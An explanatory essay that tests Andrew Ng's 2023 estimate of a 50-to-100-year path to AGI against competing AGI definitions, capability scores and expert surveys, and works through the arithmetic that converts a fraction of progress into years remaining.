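# Does one year of progress in large language models point to a fifty-to-hundred-year path to AGI?

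## The claim and what it says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do any intellectual task a human can. Researchers' estimates of when such a system will exist differ by a century or more. In March 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera, suggested one of the longer timelines. He wrote that AI had just had a year of "wildly exciting progress" on "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey." Both quotes are from his *AGI Progress Report* (2023), the letter that opened issue 189 of The Batch, the weekly newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI.

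Ng's letter appeared on Wednesday, 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The previous week's issue of The Batch, *GPT-4 Has Landed, AI Infers Talent, LLaMA Escapes into the Wild* (2023), had covered the release. The news pages of the letter's own issue, *How AI Kingpins Lost in Chatbots, Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* (2023), confirm the date, since they report that Google had opened its chatbot Bard "on Tuesday", which was 21 March, and that a workshop on 23 March was still to come. That same week, researchers at Microsoft published an analysis of GPT-4 that leaned toward the opposite view. According to lifearchitect (2023), in *The Memo*, its original title was "First Contact With an AGI System".

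GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then train further to answer questions, reason and use tools. Ng's "past year" was the year when these models, and programs that generate images from text, reached a mass audience.

### The argument of the letter

Ng begins by asking readers which companies made two statements about their work. The first, about the challenge of building computers that "operate at anything like the level of a human mind", is from a 2011 IBM video about Watson, the system that went on to win the quiz show Jeopardy!. The second, which describes a system as a "positive multiplier for human ingenuity", is from Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Readers in 2023 might have attributed either statement to a company working on LLMs. Ng writes that both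 systems moved the field forward but also led some people to suppose that the underlying technology could do more than it could, and he thought the same was happening with LLMs.

This is a fair caution about observers. It is weaker as evidence about LLMs, because Watson and AlphaGo each did one kind of task, whereas a single LLM can draft a contract, translate it and write code to check its figures. Discounting GPT-4 could therefore be a mistake even if discounting Watson was not. In a later letter, *Don't Believe The Hype!*, Ng accepts that LLMs handle a much more general set of tasks than earlier AI did, but calls them "still highly specialized" compared with humans.

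Ng then uses a definition from Wikipedia, under which a system has AGI if it can "understand or learn any intellectual task" that people or other animals can. The word "any" means that a system doesn't qualify if even one class of these tasks is beyond it, however well it does on the rest. The word "learn" extends the definition to what a system could learn, as well as what it can do today. Ng relies on this when he remarks that humans can learn many things that AI agents are far from being able to learn, though he doesn't list any of them in the 2023 letter.

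The comparison with a calculator follows from the definition. Ng writes that LLMs, like calculators, have some superhuman abilities. Nobody takes perfect long division as a sign of general intelligence, so superhuman performance on some tasks cannot by itself show that a machine is close to AGI. But the comparison doesn't address how many tasks an LLM can do or learn, and a system that kept adding tasks would eventually become too general for the comparison to hold.

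Ng gives one example of progress. LLMs were notorious for shallow reasoning and for making things up, and researchers had improved their reasoning with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate conclusions and build on them. A model prompted this way and asked how many wheels three cars and two bicycles have works out twelve for the cars and four for the bicycles before answering sixteen. Ng counts this among the "baby steps" toward AGI and calls those steps very exciting.

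The sentence about the journey appears only at this point, and Ng moves on from it immediately. He does not think comparing AI with humans and animals is the most useful thing to do, since AI is "far from reaching this goal and also surpasses it in valuable ways". He would rather use the technology for important applications and address realistic risks of harm. The estimate is close to an aside in a letter mainly about where practitioners should direct their effort.

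Ng uses "benchmarking" loosely there to mean any comparison with people. In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score models, such as the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench. Much of the evidence about the speed of progress comes from benchmarks. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Ng explains that he distrusts benchmark scores as evidence of generality because developers know the test set in advance and end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He proposes an alternative, the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge devises work tasks that the machine has not seen.

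### Two readings of the sentence

Read literally, the sentence commits Ng to little. He writes "might be" and offers two lengths, one double the other, without giving a probability for either or explaining how he reached them. A few lines later he places AGI in an "indeterminate future", which is hard to reconcile with any number.

One year is 2% of a fifty-year journey and 1% of a hundred-year one. If the journey started in the spring of 2022, when the year of exciting progress began, it would end in about 2072 or 2122. By October 2026, about four and a half years had passed, or between 4.5% and 9% of the total. Ng does not name a starting point, but 2022 is the natural assumption because a fifty-year journey that started with the founding of the field in the 1950s would have ended before he wrote.

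These percentages are shares of the time it takes to reach AGI. They equal the shares of progress made toward AGI only if the rate of progress is constant throughout.

On a modest reading, Ng already believed that AGI was far off, mainly because humans can learn so much that machines cannot, and he used the fifty-to-hundred-year figure to put an exciting year in proportion. If so, the year's progress is not evidence for the estimate, and any support has to come from the definition of AGI and whatever abilities machines still lack.

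A stronger reading treats the year as a measurement. An observer watches AI advance at full speed for a year, sees how much is left, and concludes that the whole path will take fifty or a hundred such years. If the year covered a fraction *f* of the distance and the speed stays the same, the whole path takes 1/*f* years, so an *f* of 0.02 gives fifty years and an *f* of 0.01 gives a hundred. The conclusion follows from the premises, but Ng's letter reports no measurement of *f*. Dividing one year by his estimate would produce a value for *f*, but using that value to support the estimate would be circular.

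The wording favours the modest reading, but the stronger one deserves closer examination, whatever Ng had in mind, because it is the only reading on which a year of progress in LLMs is evidence of how many more years AGI will take.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Specialists now prefer the most informative kind, which spreads probabilities over years. Irpan (2024), for example, put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2028, 25% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. His *median year*, by which he thought AGI as likely as not to exist, was 2045. Ng's two numbers do not give such a forecast on either reading. The year 2072 could be his median or the earliest date he takes seriously, and these are very different beliefs. Someone with a median of 2080 might still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2040, which would matter a good deal to anyone planning for it.

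### Ng's estimates before and after

Ng has long taken the idea of AGI seriously. In the mid-2000s, when the topic was controversial, he co-organized a workshop on building human-level AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2010 he proposed to Google's leadership that the company train neural networks on vast amounts of data with a lot of computing power, and suggested this could lead to AGI. "I was actually quite bullish about AGI, even back then," he told TIME in its profile *Andrew Ng*.

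A year before the "journey" letter, he wrote another, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), subtitled "Hope or Hype?". He gave no date for AGI, writing that there was "no telling if or when" it would exist. He expected that some combination of learning algorithms, "likely yet to be invented", would achieve it someday, but he also wondered whether scaling up certain existing algorithms might let networks learn more complex patterns. He compared AGI with cold fusion, where decades of disappointment had made it risky for responsible scientists to discuss the subject, and he was glad that the hype had lately died down. A week later, in *AI For President* (2022), he named fusion energy, longer lifespans and space colonization as grand challenges that inspired him in the same way.

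Between March 2022 and March 2023, Ng went from giving no number of years until AGI to giving a range of fifty to a hundred. He did not explain the change. He may have learned something from the year's progress, or he may only have wanted to answer a new wave of speculation with a figure people would remember.

In later statements, he still says AGI is far off but doesn't repeat the figure. In *Don't Believe The Hype!*, which he wrote after a student asked whether eighteen-year-olds were already too late to contribute to AI, he puts AGI "decades away or longer". His reasons are more specific than in 2023. He would not trust a leading LLM by itself to prioritize his calendar or screen resumés, tasks that firms give to junior staff. One of his teams did build a decent resumé screener, but it took a lot of customization. He also says engineers have few tools for getting a system to learn from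 feedback and repeated exposure to a particular job, and that those tools are inefficient. In November 2025 he told NBC News that AI "is amazing and it is also highly limited", a remark that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*.

The clearest recent statement comes from Fast Company's interview *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (27 February 2026). Ng defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. He said that by this standard people are "closer than before, yet many decades away", a passage that also appears in PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). He added that some businesses had adopted looser definitions.

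Ng disagrees with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who announced in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, observed that the term has no universally accepted definition. Ng discussed Huang's claim on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, in an episode that NetEase's *吴恩达 SVG 播客访谈梳理* (2026), a Chinese-language digest, dates to 28 August. He argued that if the bar is set low enough, AGI arrived decades ago. According to a summary in the newsletter The AI Corner (2026), he also made his two examples more specific. The machine should be able to write the thesis after the equivalent of five years of study, and drive the truck on unfamiliar rainforest terrain after tens of minutes of practice. He still expected the list of such tasks to take decades to work through. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls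 the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported that three weeks after the episode, Ng called warnings of human extinction "much more science fiction than science" on Bloomberg TV.

These statements are too vague to show whether Ng's estimate has held steady for three and a half years. "Many decades" could mean a median of 2060 or 2120, and "closer than before" is true on every timeline, so he may have shortened his estimate considerably since 2023 without any of the statements revealing it. His demanding definition of AGI has stayed the same.

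Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gives a timeline for AGI that is decades shorter than Ng's. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years off. By autumn 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had moved to 2028 or 2029. Yet he names learning from new experience as an unsolved problem, much as Ng does.

### What any such estimate depends on

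Product Hunt's short explainer *How close are we to AGI, really* attributes the spread of expert opinion to differences in how people define AGI, how they measure intelligence and how fast they think the field is moving. Those are nearly all the reasons experts disagree. An estimate of the years remaining depends on four quantities, and Ng's letter gives only the first.

Ng's definition of AGI requires a system to handle every intellectual task a human can do or learn. Huang's evidently requires much less, so the two can disagree about whether the same model is AGI.

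The *distance covered* is the fraction of the way from some starting point to that line. Measuring it requires a scale on which a chatbot, a calculator and a person all have positions, and it is far from obvious that such a scale exists.

The *speed* is the distance the field covers in a year. If it were constant, the remaining time would be the remaining distance divided by the speed, and the stronger reading of Ng's sentence would need only a good measurement.

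The fourth quantity is *how the speed will change*, and over fifty or a hundred years it can outweigh the rest. Growing investment, or AI that helps with AI research, could shorten the time to AGI severalfold, while a shortage of data or money, or failure to make a needed discovery, could lengthen it. A few weeks after his letter, Ng told the AI researcher Yann LeCun in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* that the last one or two years felt like "a further acceleration of progress in AI". If that impression was right, the year he had just described was faster than those before it, and a projection at its pace would differ from one at the pace of the preceding decade.

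## How far along the route today's models are

Ng's estimate implies that AI covered 1% to 2% of the distance to AGI in the year before March 2023. Other people have put the distance covered at 49%, "70 to 80%" and, in effect, 100%. Some of that spread reflects progress between 2023 and 2026, but much of it reflects disagreement about what counts as AGI. The 49% estimate came only two months after Ng's letter and concerned the same generation of models, so progress can't explain why it is so much higher.

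### Four figures and four definitions

Alan Thompson, the consultant behind lifearchitect, keeps a public countdown to AGI. In May 2023 he moved it from 48% to 49% after seeing TidyBot, a robot that tidies rooms. His definition of AGI includes a body, so progress in robotics counts towards it. He expected the complete system in 2025. A later entry in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* puts the count at 92% in March 2025 because of Gemini Robotics, Google's models for controlling robots. Each step is Thompson's personal judgement of a piece of news, so nobody else could recompute the total.

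Thompson counts everything AI has achieved so far, while Ng's 1% to 2% covers a single year, but that difference explains only part of the gap between their estimates. Someone who thinks half the route is complete would expect another fifty or a hundred years only if progress were about to slow drastically.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This leaves out physical work and replaces Ng's "any" with "almost any". R&D World took "70 to 80%" as a measure of how close AGI was, but Brockman may have meant that he was most of the way to calling current systems AGI.

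Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived in reply to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined it as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth billions of dollars. Fridman asked whether such a system was five or twenty years away, and Huang answered, "I think it's now," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jensen Huang Says AGI is Here, and It Can Run Companies Too!* Huang imagined an AI agent creating a small app that billions of people buy for 50 cents, use for a couple of months and then abandon. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said the company had to last forever. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

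Huang claimed that an AI agent could have one lucky success, not that one already had. Ng could accept that claim and still put AGI many decades away.

| Who | When | Share of the way covered | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng | March 2023 | 1–2% in one year (implied) | Any intellectual task a human can do or learn |
| Alan Thompson | May 2023 | 49% | The abilities of an average human, with a robot body |
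| Greg Brockman | Spring 2026 | 70–80% | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer |
| Jensen Huang | March 2026 | 100% | Building a company worth billions, even briefly |

### Levels of AGI

Soon after Ng's letter, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to bring order to these definitions. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), they reviewed nine earlier accounts, from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game to a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who held that the best LLMs already were AGI. They concluded that a useful definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of its mechanism or whether it has been deployed. The definition should cover the breadth and quality of the system's abilities and rely on tasks that people value. It should require the ability to learn new tasks but not physical skills, and it should mark stages along the way instead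 of a single endpoint.

Their scheme is a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance against people:

| Level | Performance required | General systems at that level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
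| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that the people it is compared with have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

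The grid includes the examples in Ng's letter. Calculator software is at Level 0, which means no AI. Watson is Competent and AlphaGo is Virtuoso, but both are narrow. ChatGPT is at a lower level than either, but it is in the general column, which contains none of Ng's comparisons.

The grid also shows how much definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues matched the view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig to Emerging AGI, which existed in 2023. They thought many well-known definitions corresponded best to Competent AGI (Level 2), including that of Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularize the term "AGI". They matched the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to Virtuoso AGI. Ng's definition is also beyond Level 2, because it requires AGI to do any intellectual task rather than most.

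People also disagree about which human a system has to match. Thompson uses the average person, and the LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* defends a similar standard. One person replied to the post with the opposite view, arguing that most people could not do the things that make humanity's achievements interesting. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions, including one that requires a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

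The grid ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. The step from Emerging to Competent could be longer or shorter than the step from Competent to Expert, so "Level 1 of 5" does not mean 20% of the way. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected to treating generality as simply present or absent, and they proposed five degrees of it. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) used three levels, put the systems of its day on the lowest, and reserved the highest for a system that can improve itself without any human help.

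### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most systematic attempt to put a percentage on how far today's models have come towards AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs.

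Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking at which scores rise and fall together when people take many different mental tests. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow abilities beneath those. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each and divided the points among narrower tasks. In mathematics, for instance, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. A system that earns all 100 points counts as an AGI.

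| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
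| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The 30-point gain is large but uneven. Ten points come from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not process. Another thirteen come from reasoning and mathematics. Speed and both kinds of long-term memory contribute nothing.

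The memory storage tests are tasks that most people find easy, such as recalling the name of someone met the day before, summarizing the end of a draft novel that the user shared yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on all three parts of the domain: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of something, and remembering it word for word. Their training had ended, and by default they kept nothing from one session to the next.

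Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but let graders choose the test questions, so that they can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful graders can therefore arrive at different totals.

No 2026 model has an official score on this definition. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relied on the same published table. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

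### Disputed choices in the score

Weighting speed and reasoning equally, at ten points each, implies that a gain in reaction time is as important as an equal gain in the ability to solve new problems. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the psychological theory fixes the list of domains but not how to weight them, how to combine them or under what conditions to test memory. It also finds the definition unclear about whether a system that performs only when someone prompts it would qualify.

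The choice of domains matters at least as much. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical and sensory abilities, including touch and bodily movement, that appear in one standard version of the theory, because they wanted to measure minds and not bodies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight. If GPT-5 scored 57% on the cognitive half and zero on the other, its total would be about 29%. Ng's example of learning to drive a truck fits this broader list better than the purely mental one.

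The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi*, from late October 2025, objects that the testers switched off external tools for the memory tests, which made a score of zero unsurprising. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues treat searching a database, or packing weeks of material into a model's input, as a workaround that hides a missing ability. The post argues that writing out intermediate reasoning could be called a workaround too, since it uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. *A Definition of AGI* gives no clear rule for telling the two apart. It makes a stronger practical argument that long inputs are expensive and stop working well for jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

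Google DeepMind has since taken a different position on tools. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system, including any tools its makers have built in. They concede that this makes a model look more intelligent when it has better software around it. Their framework also has ten abilities, but the list differs and includes attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. They would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of them that the system outperforms on each ability.

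The result is a profile with ten values and no total. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it only with invented systems, because good tests for several of the abilities don't yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend publishing the profile alongside the total, though people quote the 57%.

### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine domains and 0% on the tenth. Its average score is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10, or 81%. If we instead assume a system is only as capable as its weakest ability, the same results give a score of 0%.

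Which rule is better depends on whether strengths can make up for the weakness. An assistant that forgets everything overnight could still be excellent at a task that takes one afternoon, and an average gives it credit for that. The same assistant would struggle in a job where people spend months learning the clients and procedures. Ng's definition includes the word "any", so a single weakness is enough to fail it. Hendrycks and colleagues are in between. Their main score is an average, but they warn that a system with no memory storage could score 90% and still have "a form of 'amnesia'". Under their weights, such a system would have to be perfect at everything else.

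Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the published scores under a range of rules. He used the generalized mean, which for *n* scores *s* is

((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average (a point above the published total), 50% when *p* is 0.5, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On that measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

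The 16% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would have given about 31%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but the scales are different, so this may be a coincidence. His calculations do show that a single profile can produce almost any figure from 0% to 58%, depending on how much one lets strengths offset weaknesses.

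The top of the scale can change the answer just as much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) combines five benchmarks into one score from 0 to 100 and gives GPT-4 a 58. That is more than twice the score Hendrycks and colleagues gave it, because 100 on this scale is set by the best model in the sample, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, and not by human ability.

### Ng's alternative test

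Ng's own proposal does away with percentages. The Turing-AGI Test, which he set out in January 2026 in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, works as follows:

1. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days and keeps it secret from the test subject.
2. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, receives a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
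3. The subject goes through a period of training, for example as a call-centre operator.
4. The subject then does the job, which in this example means taking calls, and receives feedback along the way.
5. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The judge keeps the task secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it, as Ng says they do with fixed benchmarks. Turing's original test also prevented this because the judge could ask about anything, but it rewarded deception. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. His version still lets the judge choose what to test, but it rewards useful work instead. The training period also tests whether a machine can learn a job, the part of his 2023 definition that he thought machines were furthest from meeting.

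A model might pass Ng's test but fall short on the ten-domain score because it has none of the memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Ng gives the subject an ordinary computer, so the model could write down what it learned on Monday and read its notes on Tuesday.

A machine could also pass the test without meeting the broader definition Ng gave Fast Company a month later, because the test takes place in a web browser, where a machine can't show that it can drive a truck. Ng doesn't say how many different jobs a machine must master, and success in a call centre would be weak evidence of success at everything else. A failure would be even weaker evidence about timing, because a machine that narrowly fails gets the same result as one that is fifty years from passing.

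### From a percentage to a date

Like Ng's 1% to 2%, these percentages can be converted into years only if progress is steady, and the scores give little reason to expect that. GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100, and 23 of those points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, the three domains where it did no better than GPT-4.

For the system that scores 90% on nine domains and 0% on the tenth, neither the average nor the weakest-link score measures how long the missing ability will take to develop. If it takes forty years, the system is at least forty years from AGI, even though its average is 81%. If researchers find a solution next year, the weakest-link score could jump from 0% to 90%, even after staying at 0% for years while the other domains improved.

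Thompson's countdown shows how an extrapolation can go wrong. It rose 43 percentage points in the 22 months to March 2025, and at that pace it would have reached 100% that summer. He was still keeping it in 2026, although he updated it less often than a separate checklist for superhuman AI.

A better method is to estimate each missing ability separately. Khoja and Hiscott did this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) for the ten-domain score, which Adam Khoja had helped create. They thought ordinary research and engineering would probably close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough. They expected that breakthrough to be about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, and smaller than the invention of the kind of model that all LLMs are built on. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of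 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

No system can score above 95% without earning more than half of the points for memory storage, and GPT-5 earned none of them. Khoja's dates therefore depend heavily on his judgement of how hard that one problem is. Someone who thought solving it would take a much deeper discovery could accept the 57% score and still expect AGI in the second half of the century.

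## What one year of progress says about the years remaining

On the stronger reading of Ng's sentence, a year of progress is a measurement of speed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance to AGI in *t* years, its speed is *f*/*t*. The distance left is 1 − *f*, and dividing that by the speed gives the years left:

*t*(1 − *f*)/*f*.

Ng's implied 1% to 2% in one year therefore leaves between 49 and 99 more years.

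When *f* is small, the estimate of the time left is very sensitive to it. If an observer thinks the year covered 1% of the distance, give or take half a percentage point, the time left could be anything from 66 to 199 years, and nobody can measure the distance to AGI that precisely. The ten-domain score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 in about two and a half years. Applied to those scores, the same rule gives less than four years from August 2025. That estimate is no more trustworthy, since the two long-term memory scores hadn't risen at all.

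### Researchers' estimates of the fraction

Robin Hanson applied this method in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), a decade before Ng's letter. Hanson, an economist, had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI. He guessed that in twenty years the field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level abilities, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best. He saw no noticeable acceleration, and he thought progress had even slowed over a thirty-year span, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with him.

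If twenty years of progress covered 5% of the distance, the rule gives 380 more years, and if it covered 10%, the rule gives 180. Hanson gave a looser estimate of at least a century and "maybe a great many centuries".

He continued asking experts the same question until 2017, usually after a talk or at a workshop. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, lists their answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page it kept up to date. The last column below applies the rule to five of these answers.

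| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Wendy Hall (2013) | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Thore Husfeldt (2017) | Explanations that humans understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

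Boi Faltings, by contrast, said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level before the twenty years began. Hanson wanted people to judge each field as researchers had understood it two decades earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had gone well.

A larger survey in 2016 gave much shorter times. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to consider three levels of progress in their subfield: where it was when they started, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks in that area. They then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first level to the last the subfield had covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts 107 of the 111 responses into years, leaving out those that put progress at 100% or more, and does the same for Hanson's respondents.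 ("HLAI" stands for human-level AI.)

| Respondents | Number | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| Named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Named a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 |

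The last two groups add up to 139, more than the 107 responses in the calculation, so they must overlap or one of the counts is wrong. Their medians are also odd, because the people who judged the whole field of machine learning implied an earlier date than those who judged a part, though human-level performance across the field would seem to require it in each part. This suggests that many respondents were reporting a general impression of progress.

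AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. Ng's definition requires the ability to do any intellectual task, so the date would depend on the slowest necessary subfield. If explanation is progressing at the rate Husfeldt described, that date is thousands of years away. But a few fast subfields might be enough to produce a system that speeds up the others.

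### Why the surveys disagree

Katja Grace tried to explain a related discrepancy in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015). Researchers who gave a date for human-level AI typically put it thirty or forty years away, but the progress Hanson's experts described implied centuries.

Several of her nine explanations concern the people Hanson spoke to. There were few of them, and they may have worked in slow subfields or been hard to impress. He asked in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own view. Another explanation is that the two questions lead people to estimate in different ways. People who estimate when their own project will finish tend to take an *inside view*, thinking through the steps ahead, and they badly underestimate the time. People asked about past progress are more likely to take an *outside view*, extrapolating from how long similar things have taken. Grace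 also considered that one of the questions might be so hard that the answers are meaningless.

Both sets of answers could be right under her remaining explanations. Researchers may have had reasons to expect acceleration that their descriptions of the past didn't include, or may have expected a few fast subfields to be enough. They may also have been measuring progress on a scale where steady exponential growth doesn't feel like acceleration.

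A savings account shows how much that last possibility matters. Suppose the account starts with $1, doubles every year and has a target of $1,024. After five years it holds $32, which is 3% of the way in dollars, so the fraction rule gives another 160 years. Measured in doublings, the account is halfway there, and the same rule correctly gives another five years.

The 2016 survey counts against the psychological explanation. Respondents also directly estimated the date by which human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and their median answer, 36 years from 2020, matched the one from the fraction method. So asking about past progress doesn't always produce estimates of centuries. But other ways of asking about arrival gave less consistent answers, so the exact match is partly luck.

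Experience explains more of the gap. Hanson spoke only to people with at least twenty years in their field, and when AI Impacts applied the same filter to the 2016 survey, the median rose from 36 years to 142. That figure comes from only eight people, but the median also tended to rise with experience across the groups.

Veterans and newcomers can disagree like this even if they all describe the same history correctly. Suppose a field covers 0.25% of the distance to its goal each year for fifteen years, then 2% a year for five, leaving 86.25%. A researcher who was there for all twenty years has seen an average of about 0.69% a year and, extrapolating from that, would estimate about 125 more years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen only 2% a year and would estimate about 43. Ng's letter uses an even shorter window, a single year that he considered unusually exciting.

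In the 2016 survey, 67% of researchers said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point, four saw acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown.

Natural language processing provides a rough test of the method. Cardie's 20% was the most optimistic figure among Hanson's experts, and it still implied that language software would reach human level around 2093. In 2025, twelve years after her answer, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the ten-domain score. Cardie may have had a higher standard in mind, and one subfield can't show whether the method works for the others. But the error is large, and it is in the direction we would expect if progress had sped up.

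### When the speed changes

The fraction rule can be extended to allow for a changing speed. Take the distance the field covers in a year at today's speed as one unit, and let *R* be the number of units left. At a constant speed, the journey takes *R* years. If the speed grows continuously at a rate *g*, the field covers (e^(*gT*) − 1)/*g* units in *T* years. Setting this equal to *R* and solving for *T* gives

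*T* = ln(1 + *gR*)/*g*.

In the savings account, this formula gives the correct five years. The table applies it to both ends of Ng's estimate.

| Change in speed | Years to cover 49 units | Years to cover 99 units |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 2% a year | 196 | Never |
| Falls 1% a year | 67 | 461 |
| Constant | 49 | 99 |
| Rises 2% a year | 34 | 55 |
| Rises 5% a year | 25 | 36 |
| Rises 10% a year | 18 | 24 |
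| Doubles every two years | 8 | 10 |

If the speed of progress grows by 10% a year, work that would take a hundred years at the starting speed takes about 24. If the speed doubles every two years, it takes about ten. If the speed falls by 2% a year, the field can never cover more than 50 units, where one unit is a year's progress at the starting speed, because the shrinking yearly gains add up to at most 1/0.02. The field would therefore never cover 99 units, and covering 49 would take almost two centuries.

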